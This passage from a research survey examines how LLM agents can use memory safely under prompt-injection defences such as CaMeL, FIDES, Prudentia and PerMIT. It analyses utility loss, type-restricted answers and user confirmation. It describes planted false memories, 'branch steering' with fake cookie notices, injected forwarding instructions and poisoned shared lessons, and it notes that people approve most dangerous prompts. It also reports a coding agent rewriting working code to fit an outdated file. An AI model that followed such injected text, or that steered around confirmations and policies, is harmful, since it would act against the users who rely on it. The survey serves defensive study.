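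The last column of the table is closer to what an agent's memory does. In Tao and colleagues' method, a model reviews the record of earlier attempts, identifies why they failed, and proposes changes to the skill. It tests up to four new versions, and a separate reviewer rejects changes that look useless. The resulting skills beat the human-written ones by 4.3 points. In *Evidence Over Plans*, Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a similar result on 86 tasks. Skills distilled from checked attempts outperformed human-written skills when much cheaper models used them.

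On the figures from Tao and colleagues, human-written skills still captured most of the gain:

(56.4 − 45.5) / (60.7 − 45.5) = 10.9 / 15.2 ≈ 72%

So a planner that could read only human-written lessons would keep about 70% of the benefit on these tasks. The revised skills also benefited from an automatic grader that scored each version, which most assistants don't have.

This is weaker evidence for user-authored memory than it seems, because the people who wrote these skills were not ordinary users. They drew on professional experience or public repositories, and the benchmark kept only 87 of 400 submitted tasks. A user who books travel twice a year may never learn why the last booking failed. A skill written by a stranger is not user-authored either, and it should carry the label U until someone trustworthy has checked it. Li and colleagues counted about two million public skills, far more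 than any user could review.

Choosing among them is also difficult. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance on SkillsBench dropped substantially once agents had to decide which skills to load and tell the useful ones from distractors. A short personal list would largely avoid this problem. Brevity also seems to help, since the SkillsBench tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7 points, though there were only five such tasks.

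### Instruction files for coding agents

Instruction files are closer to what a user would write, and their measured benefit is much smaller. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) collected 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such a file. They ran four coding agents with the developers' file, with a file that a model had generated from the repository, and with no file.

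Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and generated files lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.21 and 0.37), but the difference between the two was (p = 0.038). The paper's introduction gives that difference as 7%, although the two averages imply 4.4%. Generated files raised the cost of a run by more than 20%, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

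The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a package tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. A typed instruction can therefore reliably change an agent's steps without helping it fix more bugs. That may be enough for personal preferences, such as being asked before a purchase, because the user only needs the agent to follow the instruction.

Other work gives more reason to doubt that careful human authorship helps. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a study of rules for coding agents in which randomly chosen rules did about as well as human-curated ones, and only explicit prohibitions helped on their own.

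Badly matched rules can also do harm. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents passed 98.2% of hidden tests without a rules file and 90.9% with one. Nearly all the loss came from Codex CLI, which fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. One rule required agents to add idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, and another required them to do exactly what the task asked. The two rules unintentionally conflicted on these tasks, and the other three agents followed the task. A user who types preferences over several months could easily create a similar conflict.

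### Keeping typed memories current

Upkeep may be the more serious problem. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another, as happens when a team changes its practice and forgets to update the file. Claude Code and Codex CLI then added a feature to each project.

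The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code where it conflicted with the documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and every run passed its tests.

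A privileged planner could not use this remedy if outsiders can contribute to the code. The sentence works because the agent reads the code and sees that it conflicts with the file. The planner would see only the outdated file, which would mislead it just as the old instruction about Dana did. Claude Code warned the user about the conflict, but the planner could do so only if another component compared the file with the code.

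Estimates differ on how often people update their files. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after creation. Zarzycki found that 81.8% of popular open-source repositories with instruction files had edits to those files. Someone probably notices outdated lines sooner in a public project with many contributors. One person's list of preferences has a single maintainer, so the company figure may be the better guide to how often it would be updated, though neither study covers personal assistants.

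Users also lose track of what they have written. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers. Eleven rarely read their instruction files in full once the files had grown, and could not tell which rules the agent followed. In a later experiment with 132 people, those who maintained memory files by hand did worse on their tasks than those who reviewed memories the agent proposed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes human-written skills as slow to grow and maintain, and notes that they often serve as a starting point for automated methods.

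### Typed text that is not the user's own

User messages are labeled T on the assumption that they contain the user's own words, but people paste in recipes, contracts, error messages and other people's emails. Willison noted this weakness. Software can tell pasted text from typed text and could label it U, but it would then also apply that label to notes that users had written elsewhere and pasted in.

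A request can also point to text without including it. When a user types "remember the settings in this document", the user decides to save something, but the settings come from whoever wrote the document. The system should label the request T and the settings U. If it labelled the whole memory T because the user asked for it, the document's author could write instructions for the planner.

Attackers have used this gap between the user's request and the content behind it. Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024) recounts how the researcher Johann Rehberger used shared files, images and web pages to plant false memories in ChatGPT, including that a user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix. The Hacker News (2025) described a similar attack that began when a user asked ChatGPT to summarise a website with hidden instructions. The user had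 not asked it to remember anything.

Instruction files have mixed origins too. Zarzycki found that a third of the sets of instructions contained text associated with a generator, a tool or another project, or began in a change marked as AI-assisted. Because many tools leave no such marks, the real share is probably higher. In 44 cases, the web framework Next.js inserted its own block of advice to the model. Much of this text is harmless, and developers may have reviewed it, but text in a file that people normally write may not have come from a person.

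Agents nevertheless give these files a lot of authority. Xu and Wu describe how Claude Code inserts the project's file into a user message and tells the model that it must follow the contents exactly. The file gets this authority from its name and location. In a repository that accepts outside contributions, a stranger could propose a change to the file, and if a maintainer carelessly approved it, every later session would treat the stranger's text as an instruction.

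### What ChatGPT's memory rules allow

OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a much looser policy than the strict rule. Depending on the user's plan and region, memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT can save details that the user asks it to remember and others that it selects as useful. The article mentions no restriction on saving memories after ChatGPT has read a web page, a file or an email. OpenAI may have unpublished safeguards, but users cannot take those into account.

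According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's policy was to avoid saving sensitive information, such as health or religion, unless the user asked. About 7% of the memories in their sample contained such information anyway. A rule about sensitive subjects also would not stop an attacker from planting a preference for a particular airline.

Most of the controls OpenAI describes apply only after a memory has been saved. Users can correct or delete memories, and a list of sources under a response can show which chat, file or email contributed to it. OpenAI notes that both this list and the summary of what ChatGPT remembers may be incomplete.

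Two features come closer to separating trusted memories from untrusted ones. Users write custom instructions directly, so a planner could read them under the strict rule, except for any text the user pasted in. Temporary chats never create or update memories, so a user who asks about an unfamiliar web page in one can be sure that the page adds nothing to memory. However, the user has to choose a temporary chat before the conversation starts, and it won't save the user's own preferences either.

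## How far can an agent get with memories it handles only as opaque references?

A planner does not have to read a memory to use it. Suppose a user asks an agent to send last week's contract draft to Priya. The agent wrote the draft from a client's documents and copied Priya's address from an email, so both memories carry the label U. The planner can still write this program:

```
draft = recall("contract draft from last week")
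address = recall("Priya's email address", returns=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, subject="Contract draft", attachment=draft)
```

The agent loses nothing here if its planner can't read the draft or the address, provided that the search finds the right entries and a policy checks the address before the email goes out. The same method works for a booking reference, a saved file, or a study plan that the user wants to see again.

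The names must be trustworthy too. FIDES builds a variable's name from the tool's name, a counter and, where a result has named fields, the field's name. In a run that Costa and colleagues published, one variable's name contains the name of a Paris hotel, which was harmless because the user had typed it in the request. But if a memory store named its entries after email subject lines instead of numbering them, the planner would see text written by strangers.

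### How much can references do alone?

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by what the planner needs to see. Their percentages work out to 26 tasks that need only hidden values passed between tools, 51 that also need a quarantined reader to summarise or extract something, and 20 in which the right actions or answer depend on the data's content. The AgentDyn researchers counted only 6 tasks as needing a new plan, at least partly because a plan with branches written in advance could handle some of the 20.

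They also tested a planner that had no reader and could never open a variable. The table compares it with FIDES, which has a reader and can open a variable, although the policies block many sensitive tools once it does. The figures are the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four suites.

| What the planner could see | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, no policies | 84.3 | 84.0 |
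| References only, no policies | 46.5 | 18.1 |
| FIDES, no policies | 60.6 | 77.6 |
| Everything, with policies | 41.9 | 44.4 |
| FIDES, with policies | 50.0 | 60.8 |

o1's score of 18.1% is probably a better guide to what an agent can do with references alone than GPT-4o's higher score, which includes some luck. Tasks that need only references make up 21% of the total when the four suites count equally. In one task, GPT-4o had to find the price of a New Year's gift among transactions whose descriptions were hidden, and it picked the only payment dated 1 January. In a few others, the correct outcome was to do nothing.

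Adding a reader and the option to open variables brought o1 within 7 points of the unrestricted agent. Enforcing the policies then lowered its score by another 17 points. Many of the blocked tasks were banking requests to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to stop.

Prudentia, a later version of FIDES described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, recovered most of that loss. It gives the planner each tool's policy requirements and makes it justify opening a variable before doing so. With GPT-5 and no human approvals, FIDES completed 57.1% of AgentDojo tasks and Prudentia completed 72.7%. An ordinary agent with a person approving every sensitive action completed 72.3%. A capable planner given these requirements can therefore lose almost nothing on this benchmark, though the benchmark does not test memory.

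### Letting narrow answers through

Some decisions need a little information from the hidden text. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The planner has the quarantined reader answer yes or no, and it opens only that answer. If the answer is yes, the planner has the reader extract the event details and passes them to the calendar tool without reading them.

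Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo without these restricted answers, so the scores above do not measure their effect.

In *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three agents whose planners may read whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the developer wrote. Everything else stays behind opaque references. The table shows each result without and with the restriction.

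| Agent | What the planner could read | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Scores for product reviews | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Meeting scheduling | A list of time slots | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | A file number and line numbers | 49.7% → 14.6% | 94.3% → 0% |

The shopping agent's reader gives each review two numerical scores, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for relevance. The planner sees the median of each score and the number of reviews. The test result is weaker than it looks because the benchmark, WebShop, rewards a purchase for matching the requested attributes and price, so an agent could ignore the reviews and do just as well. WebShop also contains no reviews, so the researchers generated some with GPT-4o.

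Scheduling suits opaque references because the planner needs to read only the proposed times to compare them with the user's calendar. It can add the topic and video link to the event without reading them.

In the bug-fixing test, the planner never sees the bug report. It learns which file and lines to look at and has to work out what is wrong from the code. It solved less than a third as many of the 247 bugs as the unrestricted agent did. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the lack of a plain-language explanation. However, the paper's description of its measurements suggests that the defended runs used reports with the injection still attached, so a misled reader may account for part of the loss.

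Memories also differ in whether they can be reduced to simple values. A preference for economy class can be stored as a choice from a short list. Of the bug-fixing memories tested in *REM*, only the location of the fault could be stored as a file number and a few line numbers.

An answer can also be false even if its type is safe. An attacker who controls the bug-fixing agent's reader cannot tell the planner to create a file, but can point it to any line in the repository. Jacob and colleagues concede that a stock-trading agent that monitors social media has the same weakness, because someone could mislead it by posting many negative comments about a company.

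### What k yes-or-no answers allow

A planner can also use a narrow answer without ever reading it, by writing the branches in advance and letting the hidden value select one. Suppose the agent's memories of past trips hold two purchasing habits, whether the user wants to be asked before a non-refundable purchase and whether the company pays for flights:

```
history = recall("how the user buys flights")
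ask_first = ask_reader("Ask before non-refundable purchases?",
                       history, returns=bool)
company_pays = ask_reader("Does the company pay for flights?",
                          history, returns=bool)
flight = find_usual_flight(to="London")
if ask_first and not flight.refundable:
    ask_before_booking(flight)
if company_pays:
    book(flight, card="company")
else:
    book(flight, card="personal")
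```

For a non-refundable flight, the two answers have four combinations, and each leads to a different plan. With k yes-or-no answers there are 2ᵏ combinations, so the answers can lead to at most 2ᵏ plans. If the answers come from lists with m₁, m₂, … mₖ options, the limit is m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ. The same limit applies to a planner that reads the answers before writing its next step, if it makes no random choices.

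An attacker who plants a memory and controls both answers can pick any of the four plans. The worst charges a non-refundable flight to the company without asking. The attacker cannot make the agent book a hotel or transfer money, because no branch contains those steps.

The count covers steps but not the values used in them. If the program also took the destination from memory, the attacker could choose any destination, and a policy would have to catch it. Even a low count can be dangerous, because an attacker gains more by controlling the one answer that decides whether to consult the user than by controlling ten answers about seats and meals. A developer could therefore let an untrusted memory add a question for the user but never remove one.

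A planner can avoid the 1/K limit by preparing branches, but choosing among K branches takes at least log₂ K yes-or-no answers, or two when K is 4. If a reader gets each answer right 90% of the time, independently, both answers are right 81% of the time, while a single fixed plan succeeds 25% of the time. The advantage shrinks with more questions, since ten such answers are all right only 35% of the time. The MemPABench results suggest that readers may also be much less than 90% accurate.

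### Forty branches per plan

Planning in advance is especially hard for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary applications by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, because the right click usually depends on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The planner writes the whole program before any model looks at the screen, and the program then queries a quarantined model that can read images about each screenshot.

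Each program repeats a pattern called Observe-Verify-Act. It gets a description of the screen, has a model check the description against an expected condition, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and acts on the result. If the condition isn't met, the program moves to a fallback that the planner wrote in advance.

This makes the programs long. On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in applications such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP, they averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. Roughly half the steps in an OSWorld program are fallbacks that do not run on a given attempt.

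About 24 of the 40 branches depend on a model's output. If each were a separate yes-or-no choice, they would allow up to about 17 million (2²⁴) combinations. Many of those lead to the same steps or cannot occur, but nobody could review the remaining paths one by one. A reviewer would instead have to check that no single action in the program could do serious harm.

The paper's headline result is that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks, with one attempt at each and a limit of 15 steps. The protected agent solved 62 of those 109 tasks (57%) at least once in five attempts, and 31 (28%) on its first attempt. The first-attempt comparison is somewhat unfair to the protected agent, because an unprotected agent would probably also fail some of the 109 if it tried them again.

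The paper also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small open models. That figure compares the best of three protected attempts with a single unprotected one, and it includes 30 tasks that the benchmark automatically counts as successes. Of the other 339 tasks, the small model UI-TARS solved 60 without protection and 51 on its first protected attempt.

Repeated attempts are a poor substitute for memory. Something has to recognise which attempt worked, and an agent that buys flights cannot safely try five times. The planner also writes each new program without learning why the last one failed. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that fused planning succeeded on the first attempt at some tasks that had otherwise needed later ones, but could not yet replace independent attempts. The paper suggests training the planner for computer use instead of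 adding more contingencies to its prompt.

A better planner helps, and changing the planner made a much larger difference than changing the model that reads the screen. With three very different models reading the screen, the protected agent solved between 65% and 68% of the same 60 tasks in five attempts. In a smaller test of 17 tasks, the number solved ranged from 4 to 12 across nine planners, with GPT-5 the best. Weaker planners left out fallbacks for unexpected screens. Current models would probably anticipate more screens than any of the nine.

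Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES, which plans one step at a time, by letting its planner read yes-or-no answers about hidden text. An unlimited number of answers could reveal all the text, so they allowed at most 70 function calls per task and five uses of any variable, since five yes-or-no answers have only 32 combinations. This agent solved 40 of the 60 tasks in five attempts, compared with 39 for the CaMeL version using the same screen reader. But it called the planner again at every step, so it used about 30 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. The CaMeL version used about twice as many as the unprotected agent.

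### Steering the agent down a prepared branch

A program that visits websites almost always has a branch for cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues exploited this by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. The model reading the screen identified the advertisement as a notice and returned the position of its button. The program then clicked the button, which opened a site the attacker controlled. The agent had followed its program exactly. The researchers call this attack branch steering.

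A second attack altered the pixels of a banner on the medical website drugs.com. The model then directed the click to a particular drug instead of the natural products section, and justified this by describing the drug as a natural product.

Checks by additional models gave only partial protection. One compared the proposed click with the page's underlying structure and caught a simple version of the fake notice in 6 of 10 runs. Another also examined the screenshot and caught a more advanced version in 5 of 10. On 17 harmless tasks, the first check raised false alarms in 4 cases and the second in 3.

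How much harm an attacker can do depends on what the program already contains. An attacker can send the agent to another website with one false answer. To steal money, the attacker needs a program that already includes a transfer and at least two false answers that fit together, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirm button. To steal data, the attacker needs a program that both reads something and sends something.

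Developers can also limit what each action may do. COBRA, the defence proposed in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, checks web requests and tool calls against approved operations, so it can distinguish between different actions on the same site. But if the agent enters a branch that the plan did not anticipate, it may still hold permissions meant for another part of the task.

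Memory makes steering easier in one respect, because a false memory can stay in the store until the agent retrieves it, while a fake cookie notice has to be on the screen when the program looks for one. An email claiming that the user has approved all non-refundable fares could make the reader answer "no" to `ask_first` on every later booking. *AdMem* (2026) makes the general point that an attacker needs only one successful injection to benefit each time the agent retrieves the entry.

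In another respect, memory is easier to defend than computer use. Tools such as `book` and `send_email` have fixed meanings, so a policy can require trusted values for the arguments that matter most. A click at a pair of coordinates might close a window or delete a file, so whether a policy should allow it depends on what is on the screen.

### Lessons that no branch anticipates

The planner could learn from a single yes-or-no answer whether the travel desk has to approve the booking, but only if it came up with the question.

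Most learned lessons would not fit a narrow type. The memory system in *MemGuard* (2026) gives an agent up to five suggestions from earlier tasks, each with a title, a text, a condition for using it and a confidence rating. It also gives up to two warnings, each with a risk and something to check before acting. If the ratings are numbers, a type-restricted planner could read them, but it could not read the advice, which is prose.

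In one OSWorld task, the user is already on drugs.com and asks to browse the natural products database. The right link is under "Browse drugs by category", and the site's search results do not mention it by name. Planners tended to leave the site for other databases they knew from training. An ordinary agent that found the link could note its location for next time, but under the strict rule the planner could not read that note.

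Foerster and colleagues dealt with such problems by adding general advice to the planner's prompt on how to dismiss cookie notices, what to try when a search for a button fails, and why to explore a site before leaving it. This advice and the tool for checking conditions together raised the number of tasks that the UI-TARS agent solved in three attempts from 11 to 35 out of 60.

The researchers found the pattern by studying successful programs on OSWorld. Part of the 40-point gain therefore comes from lessons that a trusted person drew from past tasks and wrote down. Such lessons would probably help less on new tasks, since these came from the same benchmark that measured the gain.

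A planner could also choose from a library of such lessons. Suppose a developer or user has approved 16 numbered lessons. The quarantined reader could search the untrusted history and return the number of the lesson that fits the task, which carries as much information as four yes-or-no answers. The planner would then read only the approved text. An attacker could make the reader pick the wrong lesson but could not write a new one. This would suit recurring problems, such as expired logins and missing approvals, but the planner would still not receive any lesson missing from the library.

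The earlier formula for the loss can include this limit. Let c be the share of memory-dependent tasks for which the planner has prepared the right branch, and suppose that the reader always selects correctly. The loss in benign utility is then

d × (1 − c) × (s − b)

where d is the share of tasks that depend on memory, and s and b are the success rates on those tasks with and without it. In the earlier example, d was 0.20, s was 1 and b was 0.25, for a loss of 15 points. If the planner has prepared for 80% of those tasks, which seems possible for common preferences, the loss falls to 3 points. If it has prepared for 10%, as might happen with lessons about particular websites or code repositories, the loss is still 13.5 points. Both values of c are guesses, because none of these studies measured how often a planner anticipates what an agent learned in an earlier session.

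## Can a confirmation step make untrusted memories readable?

The planner isn't allowed to read the lesson about the travel desk, but if the user reads it and confirms that it is right, the planner can treat it as trusted. Security researchers use the term "endorsement" for a deliberate step, usually a confirmation, that turns an untrusted value into a trusted one.

With endorsement, the planner no longer has to anticipate each lesson. Before any booking, it can have the quarantined reader collect the lessons from earlier bookings, then ask the user to approve the result. In the earlier example, hiding memories reduced benign utility by 15 points. If the user approved 90% of the useful memories, the loss would fall to 1.5 points. Security would then depend on the user rejecting the harmful ones.

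### How PerMIT releases a memory

PerMIT, the memory system by Jiang and colleagues, is the most complete design of this kind. Its planner can access the memory store only through seven operations.

| Operation | What it does | What the planner gets back |
|---|---|---|
| `write` | Saves a note that the planner composed | An acknowledgement |
| `recall` | Fetches one entry | The text if the entry is trusted, otherwise an opaque reference |
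| `fill` | Has the reader search untrusted entries for a value | An opaque reference |
| `crystallize` | Has the reader write a summary, which stays untrusted | An opaque reference |
| `display` | Shows an entry to the user | An acknowledgement |
| `confirm` | Asks the user to approve an exact text for a named use | The decision and, after approval, a copy it can read |
| `evict` | Deletes an entry | An acknowledgement |

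A search that finds nothing returns the same kind of reference as one that succeeds, so that an attacker can't send the planner a signal by making searches fail. The software also stores all output from the planner's other tools as untrusted, including error messages, and tells the planner only that the call ran.

Jiang and colleagues follow one poisoned memory through these operations. In the first session, the user types a dentist's name and phone number, and the agent searches the web for the dentist. One result contains a planted instruction to forward the user's saved files to an outside address. The planner then uses `crystallize` to have the reader write notes about the dentist. The notes may repeat the instruction, but they stay untrusted, and the planner holds only a reference to them.

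In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to a sister and types her email address. The planner uses `fill` to find the number and passes the resulting reference to the email tool as the body of the message. The user typed the address, so it needs no approval, but the reference does. A confirmation screen shows the exact text to be sent, its source and the user's request. If the reader extracted the planted instruction instead of the phone number, the user sees it and can refuse. If the text is the number, the user approves it and the email goes out. The software also saves a trusted copy of the text, which the planner may read and use again with the email tool. Sending it through a different sensitive tool requires a new confirmation.

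The confirmation screen appears even though the user typed this number in the first session. PerMIT shows the screen whenever the planner passes a reference to a tool, because skipping it for familiar values would reveal something about the hidden text.

To use a lesson, the planner asks the user to approve it for "reasoning" rather than for a tool. The planner can then read the text, but it still can't pass the text to a sensitive tool without another confirmation. Sensitive tools accept a value without a new confirmation only if the user typed exactly that value or already approved it for that tool, so even an email body the planner wrote itself needs approval.

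### What the two theorems guarantee

Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this design. Action Integrity concerns the values that reach sensitive tools. For every argument v in every call to a sensitive tool t,

v ∈ Typed or (v, t) ∈ Approved

In words, the user either typed the exact value or approved it for that tool, during the call or earlier.

Reasoning Integrity concerns the planner's behaviour. Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that start alike and have the same typed input and random choices, but whose untrusted content may differ in any way. Let DT(ρ) be the full record of what the screens showed the user and what the user decided. Let Beh(ρ) be the planner's memory operations, tool calls and replies. Then

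DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

The strict rule requires the plan to be the same whatever the untrusted store contains. PerMIT requires this only when the user saw the same screens and made the same decisions. Under PerMIT, an attacker can still influence the plan, but only through something that appeared on a screen.

Both theorems assume that labels depend only on where data came from, that stored entries never change, and that the screens accurately show the text in question. Action Integrity also assumes that users approve a value only when they intend exactly that value for that tool. Reasoning Integrity instead assumes that the user types the same things in both runs, though in practice a misleading screen could affect what someone types next. Jiang and colleagues used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check the core proofs for the single-user case.

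The theorems also apply only to software that follows the design. Jiang and colleagues found an example of code departing from its intended design in Trojan Hippo Bench, the email-assistant benchmark. One of its defences should block all outgoing email once the assistant has read the inbox. With the model GLM-5 and two of the memory systems, 10% of attacks succeeded anyway. The email search tool marked the session as untrusted in one place, while the check on outgoing email looked in another.

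### Results on the email assistant's tasks

Jiang and colleagues ran PerMIT on the benchmark's seven kinds of task with several ways of answering the confirmation requests. The ideal confirmer always decides correctly. The other confirmers are language models, either the agent's own model or a small Qwen model. Each cell gives the arithmetic mean of utility, then the harmonic mean.

| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
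|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, no defence | 86/82 | 73/67 | 68/54 | 99/99 |
| PerMIT, ideal confirmer | 97/96 | 93/91 | 91/90 | 89/86 |
| PerMIT, agent's own model | 93/90 | 88/87 | 91/89 | 83/79 |
| PerMIT, Qwen3.5-2B | 87/80 | 83/77 | 78/67 | 79/73 |
| PerMIT, Qwen3.5-4B | 83/77 | 84/78 | 71/50 | 84/80 |

With the ideal confirmer, three of the four models did better than with plain retrieval and no defence. The fourth, GPT-5.4, had almost no room to improve and lost about 10 points. The gains probably came from the more capable reader that PerMIT used in place of the retrieval system, since the confirmation step can only withhold information. This reader writes code to search the store and can call other models to read long entries.

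The security results are also hard to attribute to the confirmations. Without a defence, attacks on plain retrieval succeeded 0% of the time against Sonnet, 10% against GLM-5, 20% against GPT-5.4 and 80% against Kimi. When PerMIT approved every request automatically, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for Kimi, and didn't change for the other two. Most of the improvement for Kimi therefore came without any refusals, perhaps because the reader returned clean text or the planner never saw the attacker's instruction.

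No attack succeeded with the ideal confirmer or any of the model confirmers. However, the researchers did not search for attack emails that would fool a confirming model, and some attacks never reached the confirmer because the reader had already dropped the instruction. The model confirmers also wrongly refused some harmless requests. The agents' own models refused 9% to 14%, and Qwen3.5-4B refused 32% of Kimi's, which helps explain the 71/50 in the table. The larger Qwen model was not consistently better than the smaller one.

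### Lessons that agents confirm for one another

The email tasks do not test lessons that add steps to a plan. A second experiment comes closer to testing them, using the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. PerMIT has a version for groups in which each approval also counts towards a shared verdict. Once ten reviewers have approved an entry, any member's planner may read it without further confirmation. If a reviewer rejects an entry, its promotion to this shared status pauses until a panel of later users settles the dispute.

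Communities of 12 to 90 agents worked through telecom problems, wrote down what they learned and reviewed each other's entries. Fresh agents then attempted 24 new tasks twice each. The table gives average scores, out of 1, for the communities of 90.

| What the agent could read | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared lessons | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| A manual written by experts | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
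| Lessons that reviewers had confirmed | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Shared lessons without the confirmation filter | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Across all four community sizes, confirmed lessons raised the score by 0.14 for Sonnet (95% interval 0.07 to 0.21) and 0.11 for Kimi (0.03 to 0.20). GLM-5, which had little room to improve, showed no detectable gain. For Sonnet and Kimi, the confirmed lessons did at least as well as the experts' manual, so a confirmation step can preserve much of the value of learned procedures.

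The last row suggests how much the filter lowered performance when nobody was attacking. Sonnet scored 0.08 higher with the 71 unfiltered lessons than with the 48 filtered ones, though the comparison is rough because the two sets also differed in content. To test security, the researchers submitted 12 entries containing injected instructions, and none received enough approvals.

The same procedure brought no gain on banking tasks with any of the three models. Jiang and colleagues explain that those tasks mostly require finding information in documents the agent can already search, whereas the telecom lessons came only from experience. The telecom gains came mostly from one type of problem, faults with picture messages.

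No people took part in the experiment. Within each community, the same model wrote and reviewed the lessons. The experiment therefore shows that confirmed lessons can help a planner, but not whether ordinary users could confirm them.

### How often would an agent have to ask?

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* proposes two ways to measure how much an agent relies on people. For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of actions that the security policy cannot clear and a person must approve. Then

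human load = the sum of v(τ) over all completed tasks

TCR@k = the share of tasks completed with at most k approvals each

The paper argues that comparisons of defended and ordinary agents are often unfair because they score the defended agent at k = 0 but let the ordinary agent take any action, as if a person had approved each one. The table gives results for o3-mini on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. For these results, the ordinary agent must ask before every consequential action, such as sending an email.

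| Agent | Approvals needed, all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with integrity labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Labels and hidden variables thus remove most of the approvals. Prudentia needed none on another benchmark, WASP, but WASP's user tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither depends on the page's content.

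Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text instead of approving each action based on it. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which needs a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten after one question instead of asking for ten approvals. But if the user overlooks a planted eleventh item, the agent can carry that out too without asking again. The paper assumes that people always answer correctly and does not test this with real users.

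Agents may need to ask for confirmation more often when they use memory. On 120 harmless checks, PerMIT made between 0.8 and 1.0 confirmation requests per check, depending on the models, while Prudentia needed 17 approvals, or fewer than one for every five AgentDojo tasks. PerMIT's checks were designed to exercise memory, so everyday use would probably need fewer requests.

PerMIT saves approved values, so the user does not have to approve the same value for the same tool twice, but it does not save refusals in this way. If the planner tries a rejected value again, the user has to answer the same question again, and the design sets no limit on how often this can happen.

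### How carefully do people answer?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people face many such requests and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The best recent figures are in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most of the commands are probably safe.

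A more informative experiment used 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt's text with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Even so, an assistant that asked one question per task would reach 50 questions in a busy day.

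In the same report, Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that human review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information, such as when it showed a command that ran a script but not what the script would do.

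People without a software background also approve actions they did not ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of these extra actions. The share was still 32% after excluding a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which was arguably helpful and which most people allowed.

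Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, as the London traveller does for non-refundable purchases. These participants saw fewer prompts, 10.9 instead of 18, but still approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. The two groups saw somewhat different prompts, so the comparison is not a clean test of why.

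These results weaken PerMIT's calculations for groups. Its worked example assumes that each honest reviewer spots a poisoned entry at least 60% of the time. If an attacker controls two of the ten approvals, eight honest reviewers have to miss the entry, which has a probability of at most

(1 − 0.6)⁸ ≈ 0.0007

An entry can also get through after a disputed review, which raises the limit to about 0.9% per attempt. If reviewers caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the first figure would become

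(1 − 0.136)⁸ ≈ 0.31

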